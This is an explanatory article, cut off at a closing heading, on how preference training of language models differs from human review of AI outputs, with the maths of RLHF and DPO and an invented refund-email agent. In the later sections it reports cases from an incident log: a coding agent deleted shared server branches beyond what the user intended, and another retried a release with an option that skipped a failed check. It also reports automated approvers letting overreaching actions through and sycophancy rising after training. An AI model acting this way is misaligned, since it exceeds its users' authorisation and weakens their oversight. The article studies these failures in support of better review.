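# Preference training and human review of AI outputs: how they differ, why they are confused, and what each can guarantee

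## What are the two kinds of human judgement that get confused?

Companies that build and use AI systems draw on human judgement at two points. In preference training, before release, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer uses their choices to adjust the model so that it gives the preferred kind of answer more often. In human review, after release, a person may check a particular answer or proposed action and approve, change or stop it. Both are called "human feedback" and "human in the loop", and people often cite evidence of one as proof of the other.

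In an invented example, an online furniture shop uses an AI system to handle refund requests. A customer bought a desk and a lamp for €240 in total, kept the desk and returned the lamp, which cost €40. The system drafts a polite email promising a refund of €240. A clerk notices that only the lamp came back and stops the email. Months earlier, someone working for the company that developed the underlying model had compared two draft emails to a different, made-up customer and picked the politer one. Both people gave "human feedback" on a refund email, but only the clerk saw the email drafted for this customer.

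The shop's system is an agent, an AI system that takes actions over several steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, tools for looking things up or acting, and instructions that define how it behaves. OpenAI, which develops such models itself, lists sending emails among the typical tools and refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent. In the example, the shop wrote the instructions and connected the tools, but the developer supplied the model. Whatever the rater contributed is inside the model, where the shop cannot see it.

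### The rater, months earlier

A model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training, determine how it responds to an input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training in several stages. The developer first trains the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights, which gives it a broad command of language and facts. A second stage refines the model and includes preference training, whose best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer or a customer later deploys the finished system, which then uses the weights it already has to turn inputs into outputs, such as the text of an email.

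The people who supply the preferences are called raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes their work. In an early interface from the developer Anthropic, the rater converses with a model, receives two possible answers and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale that also records by how much. The developer commonly reduces the mark to a choice of one answer over the other. Raters for the most popular models are largely professionals, and developers often hire them through data companies. The developer and the data company agree on detailed written instructions, and the data company delivers the comparisons in batches. The rater who preferred the polite email was following such instructions and did not know that a furniture shop would later use the model.

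The judgement is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is better than the alternative but often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater could have chosen the politer of two drafts even if both promised the wrong sum.

The developer combines this choice with many others and adjusts the weights so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. Every email the model drafts, for this shop or for anyone else, then comes out a little more polite. The email about the lamp is polite partly because of the rater's choice, but the sum in it is still wrong.

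### The clerk, today

The shop had arranged for the clerk to receive the email. Agent developers provide permission prompts, in which the agent asks a person to approve a single action before taking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asks its user before it runs a command or modifies a file. For customer service, OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight, at least until there are grounds for confidence in the agent. Suppose the furniture shop followed that advice by holding any email that promises more than €100 until a clerk reviews it.

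According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a manual for programmers, the model can still propose the action, but the software does not carry it out. The software records that an approval is pending, saves the state of the run (the agent's work on this one task) and waits, for a long time if necessary. Once someone approves or rejects the action, the agent continues from where it stopped. If the reviewer rejects the action, the shop's software can attach a message, and OpenAI's companion manual, *Human-in-the-loop*, specifies that the message goes back to the model for that particular action.

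So the clerk rejects the email and adds a note that the customer returned only the lamp. The model receives this note as further input and writes a second draft, which promises €40. Since €40 is below the threshold, the new email goes out without anyone reading it.

The first email could not reach the customer until the clerk approved it. But the clerk could review only the emails that the shop's rule selected. If the first draft had promised €60 for the €40 lamp, it would have gone straight to the customer. Such a rule can be even narrower. For example, the sample email tool in OpenAI's manual requires approval only if the subject line contains the word "spam".

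The model's weights did not change during this process. The second draft differed from the first because the model received a different input.

| | Preference comparison | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| When | During training, months before the email existed | In use, before the email goes out |
| By whom | A rater working for the developer or its data supplier | A clerk at the shop |
| On what | Two sample answers to the same prompt | One real email to one customer |
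| What it changes | The model's weights, together with many other comparisons | Whether this email goes out; the weights stay the same |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | For this email, or for the rest of the run if the shop's software makes the decision a standing one |
| What record it leaves | An entry in a training dataset: the prompt, both answers and the choice | An entry in the run's saved state: the proposed email and the decision, if the shop keeps it |

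From the training dataset, a developer can work out what sort of email raters liked, but not whether a person approved the email that a given customer received. That requires the shop's own record, and even there an approval does not always come from a person. OpenAI allows for "a person or policy" to decide, and the sample code in its manual prints "Approval required" and then approves the cancellation of an order without asking anybody. That is a shortcut for demonstration, but a programmer could leave it in. Anthropic built a mode for Claude Code in which a second model does most of the approving. Such automated checks may be worth having, but they are not human review in the sense used here, which requires a person with the power to stop the action.

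### Two opposite mistakes

The two kinds of judgement are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "human in the loop" has come to cover people who prevent harm, people who authorise actions and people whose interactions supply training data. Someone who hears the phrase can mistake people who supply training data for people who review outputs, or the reverse.

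When a developer trains a model on human preferences, people judge some of its outputs, but they finish before a customer asks the model its first question. It is a mistake to conclude from this training that people also check the answers customers receive. The mistake is easy to make because "humans review the model's answers" could describe either kind of judgement. Some sales material comes close to encouraging it. Twine's *RLHF vs RLAIF*, a vendor's guide to training methods, recommends RLHF where a bad answer has serious consequences and the buyer needs a clear chain of accountability, for example in regulated work, "where you want human review integrated into the training loop". A reader in a regulated business could easily think this means that a person signs off on the model's answers.

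Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether a "human in the loop" acts during training or during use. Their paper, *Humanwashing*, is about how the phrase can make systems look safer than they are. They observe that feedback loops for learning "are not designed to provide oversight". The refund case supports this, because more raters at the developer would still not have put the €240 email in front of anyone.

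Some people argue that preference training will eventually make models so dependable that nobody needs to review their outputs. Mitchell and colleagues reject this view because they think it rests on future advances that no one has demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will keep failing some of them. Whoever is right, this view is different from mistakenly believing that the raters in preference training already review the outputs users receive. Someone can expect review to become unnecessary while knowing that the raters don't do it.

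The opposite mistake is to believe that rejecting an output teaches the model not to repeat it. The software company Databricks writes in *Human in the loop*, its explanation of the term, that "every correction becomes another learning opportunity." This can be true of the kind of system Databricks has in mind, a well-designed one that carries corrections back into the model, but correcting an output does not teach the model by itself. When the clerk stopped the email about the lamp, the shop gained one correct refund. If another customer keeps a bookcase and returns a chair tomorrow, the agent will start with the same weights and instructions, without the clerk's note, and the model will be as likely as before to promise the price of the whole order.

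A model stays unchanged until its developer retrains it, according to an article from the University of Sydney (2025), and any facts a chatbot stores about its users are kept in the application around the model. The clerk's mistake is understandable, because the agent corrected its draft within moments of being told what was wrong, and in a human colleague that would be good evidence of learning. Chatbots that store facts about their users strengthen the impression. Some participants interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) pictured a chatbot's memory as an extension of its training data. Anthropic instructed an earlier version of Claude to tell dissatisfied users that it "cannot retain or learn from the current conversation" and to direct them to a thumbs-down button that sends feedback to the company (*System prompts*).

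That button makes the boundary less clear, because a rating or a rejection can become training data if someone collects it and trains a model on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, developers may train on the ratings users give inside a product or only use them to compare models. The shop can respond more quickly by adding a line about partial returns to the agent's instructions. In each case, someone has to act after the rejection, and the clerk who clicked "reject" usually cannot tell whether anyone did.

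### What turns on the difference

A buyer who makes the first mistake ends up without a reviewer. If the furniture shop's supplier promises "human feedback at every stage" but means the raters who helped train the model, the shop must find and pay its own clerk, decide which emails the clerk sees, and accept that some refunds will wait until morning. The second mistake costs money later. A manager who believes that the agent has learned from three months of rejections may raise the threshold from €100 to €500, and so remove the check while the fault is still there. A buyer who hears that the product "learns from your corrections" should ask what changes, who changes it and when. If the supplier retrains the model on the shop's corrections, the buyer should also ask how the supplier handles the customer names and orders in them.

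A regulator tends to arrive after something has gone wrong, such as the shop sending several hundred customers the wrong sum. Records of preference training may support a claim about tendencies, for instance that raters liked this model's emails better than its predecessor's, but they cannot establish that anyone with authority looked at the emails in question. To find that out, the regulator has to ask about the reviewers, and can use the points that Wilson and colleagues want designers and researchers to examine: who is involved, what they can see, when they can step in, and whether stepping in has any real effect. If the shop offers a long list of rejected emails as proof that it has dealt with the problem, the regulator should ask what it changed afterwards, because the list proves only that clerks caught those emails. A new instruction, a changed rule or a retrained model would be evidence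 of a repair.

The person affected by a decision has the most direct interest in whether a human reviewed it. If an AI agent refuses a customer's refund for a lamp, the customer will want to know whether a person looked at the case and whether anyone can reverse the decision. The raters can't help with either, because they did their work before the claim existed and knew none of its facts. An assurance that "people trained this system" therefore leaves the customer with nobody to appeal to. A clerk with the power to overturn the refusal can correct it, but only for that claim. If the same customer returns another lamp next month, the same model may refuse the refund again.

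## How does a preference judgement change a model?

A preference comparison consists of a prompt (the text the model received), a chosen answer and a rejected one. A single comparison has almost no effect on a model's weights, so a training program processes many thousands of them to change the model.

The best-known early account of the procedure is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how the company turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Developers have since added stages and replaced some of the people giving feedback with models, but they still use the underlying mathematics, and InstructGPT is still the easiest example of it.

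### From prompts to comparisons

Preference training needs a model that can already produce reasonable answers. OpenAI's contractors therefore began by writing good answers, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 such examples. It then took a second set of about 33,000 prompts. Roughly four fifths came from customers who had tried earlier versions on a test page, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. The contractors wrote the rest.

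For each of these prompts, the model produced between four and nine answers, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. A ranking gives one comparison for every pair of answers, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

The raters followed written instructions that asked for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. These aims can conflict, and OpenAI told the raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they later evaluated the finished models. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders. What the model learns from a "human preference" therefore depends partly on which aims the writers of the instructions chose to put first.

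### From comparisons to a score

Comparisons cover only the answers that raters saw, so the developer trains a reward model to judge other answers. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which produces a single number for a prompt and an answer instead of the next word.

The link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

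P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability is 0.5 if the two scores are equal, about 0.73 if A scores one point more, and about 0.95 if A scores three points more.

Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For a comparison in which the rater chose A, the reward model's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

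loss = −ln σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the rater preferred A but the reward model scores A and B equally, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The loss falls to 0.313 if A scores one point higher than B, and rises to 1.313 if B scores one point higher than A. The training program calculates a small change to each of the reward model's weights that would reduce the loss, makes those changes and moves on to the next comparisons.

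The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every answer's score would change nothing, so the scores, like the raters' choices, only compare answers with each other, and no particular score means "acceptable".

According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a single number also has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. Economists can prove that one number represents a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions, because they drift, depend on how the question is asked and are sometimes circular.

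The scores can still be useful, because the formula can serve as an approximation even when raters are not perfectly consistent. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some raters. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of those raters' preferences and 69.6% of the preferences of raters left out of the training. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have, but were still wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

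### From a score to new weights

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 further customer prompts for this stage, with no human judgements attached, so people influenced the scores only through the reward model.

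A program that pursues a score relentlessly will also find answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken about them. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones it learned from. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

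maximise: average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

In this objective, p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to the prompt, and p₀(y) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift between the two as the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the answers the model in training now produces. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and an answer that has become about 2.7 times as likely counts as 1 in the average. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how far it can change to increase the reward.

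The developer can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers, fit a new reward model and repeat the process. Eventually the developer releases one of the resulting versions.

InstructGPT's three steps are now only part of a typical pipeline. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training that include both preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that method, a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running tests on code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mostly on problems that a program could check, and added preference reward models near the end to improve general answers. Some newer recipes train several specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and then train a single final model to match them.

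The penalty for drift has also become optional in some stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes removing it from reinforcement learning as common practice, and the developers saw no resulting instability or over-optimisation. But most of the rewards in that stage came from automatic checks, and a program that verifies a sum is harder to exploit than a model that predicts what raters like. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the penalty can be removed when training against a preference reward model.

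### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning is laborious, because the developer has to run several models at once and keep generating new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the comparisons directly, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible model gives each answer y the probability:

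p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, and divided by Z to make the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to compute it in practice. But the equation can be turned around to give the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(y) = β × ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β × ln Z

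Z is the same for every answer to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a comparison in which the rater preferred A to B:

loss = −ln σ( β × ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β × ln(p(B)/p₀(B)) )

An implied reward replaces the separate reward model. It equals β times the change in an answer's log-probability since training began.

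For example, suppose β is 0.1, a value still in use. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports a DPO run with that setting that used 89 comparisons and took four and a half minutes of computing. Suppose also that the rater preferred A, a polite reply to a customer, to B, a curt one-line reply that the starting model gives once in fifty attempts. Training raises the log-probability of A by 1 and lowers that of B by 2.

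| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of A | 0 | +1 |
| Change in log-probability of B | 0 | −2 |
| β × (change for A − change for B) | 0 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Implied probability that A beats B | 0.5 | 0.574 |
| Loss | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0.554 |
| Probability that the model gives B | 0.02 | 0.0027 |

A rise of 1 in log-probability makes A about 2.7 times as likely, and a fall of 2 makes B about 7.4 times less likely. If the shop sent this prompt 10,000 times, the model would still give the curt reply about 27 times, down from 200.

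The gradient of the loss determines how the weights move at each step. In DPO it raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. A weighting factor scales both changes according to how badly the implied rewards still rank the pair. In the example this factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.43 as the model comes to favour A. Had the model favoured B by the same margin, the factor would have been about 0.57. Training thus concentrates on the comparisons that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this factor could make a model's output incoherent.

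The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the log-probability of A had *fallen* by 1 and that of B by 4, the gap would still be 3 and the loss 0.554, even though the model would have become less likely to give the preferred answer. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice, with the rejected answer falling further. Because probabilities must add up to 1, other answers then become more likely, including answers that no rater compared. Researchers have suggested that this encourages behaviour the training data never addressed, but how much this matters in practice is unclear.

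DPO's appeal is its simplicity. In several comparisons cited by Lambert, reinforcement learning performed slightly better, but developers of leading models still use DPO and related methods extensively, partly because they can test changes to the data quickly.

### Why a rejected answer remains possible

The exact solution also shows why preference training cannot rule an answer out. The new probability is p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, and Z is positive and finite for ordinary finite rewards. So if the starting model could give an answer at all, the best possible model under this objective can still give it, though a bad reward makes it less likely.

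Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, a good one with probability 0.98 and a bad one with probability 0.02, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With β at 0.1, the odds of the good answer over the bad one are multiplied by exp(10), about 22,000, and the bad answer's probability falls to about one in a million. With β at 0.5, the factor is only about 7.4, and the bad answer appears about once in 360 attempts.

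The starting model gives every answer some probability. A language model scores each possible next word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) and turns the scores into probabilities with exponentials, so no word with a finite score gets exactly zero. Without the drift penalty, β is zero and the exact solution no longer applies. The ideal result would then be a model that always gives a top-scoring answer, but real training stops after a finite number of steps, with finite weights, so other answers keep some probability. Similarly, DPO's loss on a single comparison keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, but training never brings that probability all the way to zero.

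The software around a model can exclude some answers outright. Many systems do this by ignoring the least likely words when they generate text. But that rule selects by likelihood, so if the model gives "€240" a high probability as the end of the sentence about the lamp, the rule leaves it in.

The one-in-a-million figure applies to one exact answer to one prompt. That would be good enough for many purposes, but a model can promise the wrong refund in countless different wordings, most of which no rater has compared. The formula cannot determine how far the effect of training carries over to those wordings, so that has to be measured.

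### The raters and what they see

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured how well candidates answered sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft threshold of 75% for agreement. The test therefore favoured people who already judged as OpenAI's researchers did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of these contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" in general.

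Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. They mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive. This is weak evidence about working conditions, because fewer than half of the contractors replied and the company paying them asked the questions.

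Later workforces are harder to describe. Lambert puts a small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over perhaps six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early work. He estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Developers pay these prices, which don't show what raters earn. Lambert considers it an open question who the raters are and how their workplace affects their choices. Laboratories don't normally publish their instructions to raters either. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy.

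InstructGPT raters saw a prompt and several answers, but didn't know where the answers would be used. OpenAI at first asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how outputs would eventually be used. Raters instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so a careless choice usually went into the data without a second rater checking it.

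The raters mostly compared answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changed the model's weights, so the released version was different from the one they had judged. During that stage, the reward model scored the new answers. The raters have finished their work by the time a user's prompt arrives. If a developer wanted a rater to see an answer before the user did, it would have to hold the answer back until the rater had read it, which would be human review.

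### When another model makes the choice

These formulas don't require a person to choose the winning answer. Training runs the same way whoever or whatever chose it. Developers have had a strong financial reason to use AI models as judges instead of people. Lambert estimates that a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than one cent, and that a human one costs at least a hundred times as much.

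In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model makes the preference judgements. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as that an answer should not encourage violence. A model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle from the list, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. The developer then trains on these choices as it would on human ones.

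One recent pipeline, described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), generated four answers to each prompt and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to score most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. It then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, keeping the pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the lowest by at least two points.

The Olmo 3 developers used no judge for the version of their model that reasons at length before answering. They collected 200,000 prompts and had two models from the Qwen3 family answer each one, with one model about fifty times the size of the other. They marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without checking which was better. They chose this method because training their model to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse. Training it on the contrast between strong and weak answers improved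 it.

A model trained with a rule like this can also learn things that nobody intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a version of Olmo 3 trained partly on such pairs and partly on pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage.

People still contribute to such pipelines, but less directly. They write the principles, choose the judging model and supply some of the prompts. About 40,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, for example, came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Some developers also use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and have a model apply them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant training signals for tasks where no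 program can check the answer. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that replacing human choices with AI ones shifts what must be checked from the raters to the text of the principles, and that developers should also test whether the judging model applies those principles consistently.

Whether AI judgements are as good as human ones depends on the task. Some early studies, mostly of chat, found that AI judgements could completely replace human comparisons. Later work that included reasoning tasks got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased, for instance towards the judging model's own style. This rule somewhat understates the systematic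 bias in human comparisons, since Lambert also warns that human preference data favours long answers and flattery.

We know how much of the signal still comes from people for only some models. A fixed rule, not a person, picked the winner in all 200,000 comparisons for Olmo 3's reasoning version. NVIDIA has trained its Nemotron models on a mixture of AI feedback and human comparisons from Scale AI. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences is unknown for the latest models in general, although companies across the industry regard human data as a major competitive advantage. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a person made any of the comparisons used in a model's "preference training". The supplier would have to disclose whether raters, another model or a rule made the choices.

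## What does a reviewer's decision change, and when does it train the model?

Raters compare outputs so that a developer can train a model on their choices. Reviewers decide what happens to one output or action, and their decisions train a model only if somebody later turns them into training data. Even without training, a reviewer's refusal can affect what an AI system does next by changing the text the model reads or the settings of the software around it.

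### One refusal, step by step

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its programming agent, Claude Code, did more than the user intended. In one case adapted from that log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project. Some exist only on a programmer's own computer, and others are on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

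Suppose the agent had been running in its default mode, which asks the user for permission. The user would see the delete command, perhaps with the agent's short description of its purpose, and would have to judge the action from that. The description can mislead the user. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic approver, the second model that can stand in for the user, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

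The user refuses and adds that the branches on the server belong to other people. The software passes this message back to the agent, as with the clerk's note about the lamp. Anthropic's instructions for programmers and Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* both describe this arrangement. The agent then proposes to delete only the old branches on the user's computer, and the user approves.

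The second route is not always better than the first. In another case from Anthropic's log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The automatic approver therefore sends an instruction with each refusal to find a safer path and not work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and calls in a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the run. These limits are necessary because a refusal blocks only one command, and an agent can often reach the same result with another.

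### Four levels of effect

The user's refusal can have an effect at four levels, and only a change to the weights is training.

| What the refusal affects | What carries the effect | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|
| This action | The software that holds the command | When the agent proposes another action |
| The rest of the session | The text of the refusal in the model's input | When the session ends or the text drops out of the input |
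| Later sessions | A saved rule, an instruction or a stored memory | When someone changes or deletes it |
| The weights | Training data made from the decision | When the developer retrains or replaces the model |

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly distinguishes between the information in a model's weights, the text in its current input, and the logs, profiles and documents that a product stores outside the model. Lin argues that people are often confused about whether chatbots learn from conversations because they mix these up, and suggests asking where a particular product stores a piece of information and how the product reuses it.

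Within a session, a reviewer's refusal is text in the conversation like any other, so the model can use it only while it remains in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Approvals stay in the conversation too, and can have effects the reviewer did not intend. Anthropic tested its automatic approver on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the approver let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

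A saved rule lasts longer and is stricter, because the software applies it whatever the model writes. Anthropic's instructions let a reviewer "approve and remember", after which matching actions skip the permission prompt, so one click can remove many later reviews. The options include no equivalent for refusals, so users have to set up lasting prohibitions separately. Anthropic found that many users had saved very broad rules for convenience, such as one allowing any command. Its automatic mode suspends the broadest of these rules, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would bypass the approver.

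A stored memory is weaker than a rule, because it is a note that the product adds to the model's input in later conversations, and the model may not act on it. Users also have little say in whether ChatGPT stores a correction, or anything else, as a memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed ChatGPT histories that 80 people had obtained from OpenAI and donated to research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, and the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something in only 84 cases, about 4%. The researchers searched for particular words, so they may have missed indirect requests.

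A correction can first be stored for reference and later used as training data. Weber and Taneja (2026) propose this design for professional work in *The Digital Apprentice*. When a professional corrects an output, the system stores the original and the correction as a pair, and looks up relevant pairs when it handles later requests. This does not change the model, and the company can reverse the effect by deleting the pair. Once enough pairs have accumulated, the company may use them to train the model, for instance with DPO, though Weber and Taneja do not specify how many are enough. Their small pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, used another model to score the answers before any person had validated them, so it did not test whether training on corrections improves the model.

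Companies also use people's decisions to inform changes to a product without training a model on them. Anthropic drew its 52 test cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and used them to measure the approver's errors. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for a feature that suggests code edits, tries the most promising ones on a small share of real requests, and tracks how often programmers accept or hide the suggestions. Those decisions help determine which model everyone receives next, but GitHub can make that choice without training a model on them.

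### When the reviewer looks

Whether a decision can prevent harm depends on when the reviewer makes it. Requiring approval before an action gives the reviewer the most control but causes the most waiting. Weber and Taneja would therefore loosen this requirement in stages, separately for each skill. At first a person checks every draft, then the agent may act with approval, and finally it acts alone while a person handles exceptions. Moving a skill up a stage requires a falling rate of corrections and a person's explicit authorisation, but the system moves it back down automatically if quality drops.

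The furniture shop could instead use a veto window, in which its software holds each refund email for 30 minutes and then sends it unless a clerk objects. Customers would wait less, and an attentive clerk could still stop a wrong refund. But if the clerk is at lunch, the email goes out as if the clerk had agreed to it. If the log records only objections, nobody can tell from it whether the clerk read and accepted an email or never opened it, which matters if someone later treats the lack of an objection as approval.

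Review after the fact suits actions that people can undo. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without asking, because programmers keep earlier versions of those files and can inspect the changes later. A clerk who finds a mistaken promise in a sent email the next morning, however, can write to the customer again but cannot take the promise back. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, where the agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This helps people judge related actions, but it prevents harm only if the changes have not yet taken effect.

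Sampling reduces the work further because people check only some outputs. Suppose the shop sends 2,000 refund emails a month, 20 of them are wrong, and a clerk checks 100 chosen at random. On average the sample contains one wrong email, and about 36% of the time it contains none. Over several months the shop can estimate how often its agent makes mistakes, but the check doesn't help most of the customers whose refunds are wrong. A check done after the emails are sent doesn't stop any of the wrong ones.

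### Do people think their corrections train the model?

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 Chinese participants. Some mistakenly thought that a chatbot's memory ended with the chat window, and some opened a new chat to get rid of an instruction that had gone wrong. Among those who took memory for a form of training, one wondered whether it involved "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" and training the model on the result. ChatGPT's memory does not work this way, though a company can use old conversations like this to train a later model. Several participants, including some with technical backgrounds, admitted that they did not know how memory worked.

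Privacy research more often finds that people believe their conversations leave no trace. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), drawing on earlier work, states that most users assume that what they disclose stays within one chat. People who know about training may also misjudge their control over it. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which many participants misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting their data would do.

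In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) examined 11,429 real conversations about programming from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no memory, internet access or tools. A model picked out likely misconceptions about the chatbot, and people checked them. In 450 conversations, the user asked for something that required an ability the chatbot lacked, most often opening a web page. Only eight users referred to an earlier conversation as if the chatbot could remember it, and only six assumed that it knew about developments after its training.

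These low counts do not show that few people believe chatbots learn from corrections. Someone can correct a chatbot every day without writing down what they expect the correction to do, and O'Brien and colleagues could count only assumptions visible in a request. They did not look for this belief, and the interviewers did not ask directly whether rejecting an answer teaches the model to avoid it. The studies establish that people confuse memory, conversation and training, but not how many reviewers think their rejections train the model.

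### How a decision reaches the weights

A developer needs the right to use a refusal before training a model on it, and the terms differ between products. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. The chatbot that O'Brien and colleagues studied was free, but only for people who agreed to share their transcripts. Weber and Taneja's design keeps each customer's corrections within that customer's own environment. A furniture shop therefore can't infer from a consumer chatbot's terms what will happen to decisions that its clerks make in the shop's own software. It needs to read the terms for the service it buys and check whether they cover approvals and refusals as well as conversations.

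Someone must also record the decision with the prompt and the output. People in the EU can request a copy of the data that OpenAI holds about them, and Dash and colleagues describe these files as including a list of the answers the user has rated. So OpenAI keeps the ratings, but the list does not show whether any were used in training. The clerk's decisions may exist only in the shop's records, and the developer, who has the weights, cannot train on those decisions unless the shop sends them.

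The developer then has to convert the decision into a form that training can use. A refusal alone is not a preference comparison, because it concerns only one answer. If the clerk changes €240 to €40, the developer can treat the corrected email as preferred and the original as rejected. Without a correction, the developer can give the refused email a low reward. But the reward does not record why the clerk refused, so an email with the wrong sum and one with the wrong name may receive the same reward.

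Finally, the developer has to train the new version, test it and release it. Even if all this happens, the new weights come too late to affect the email that the clerk stopped.

### Products that train on their users' reactions

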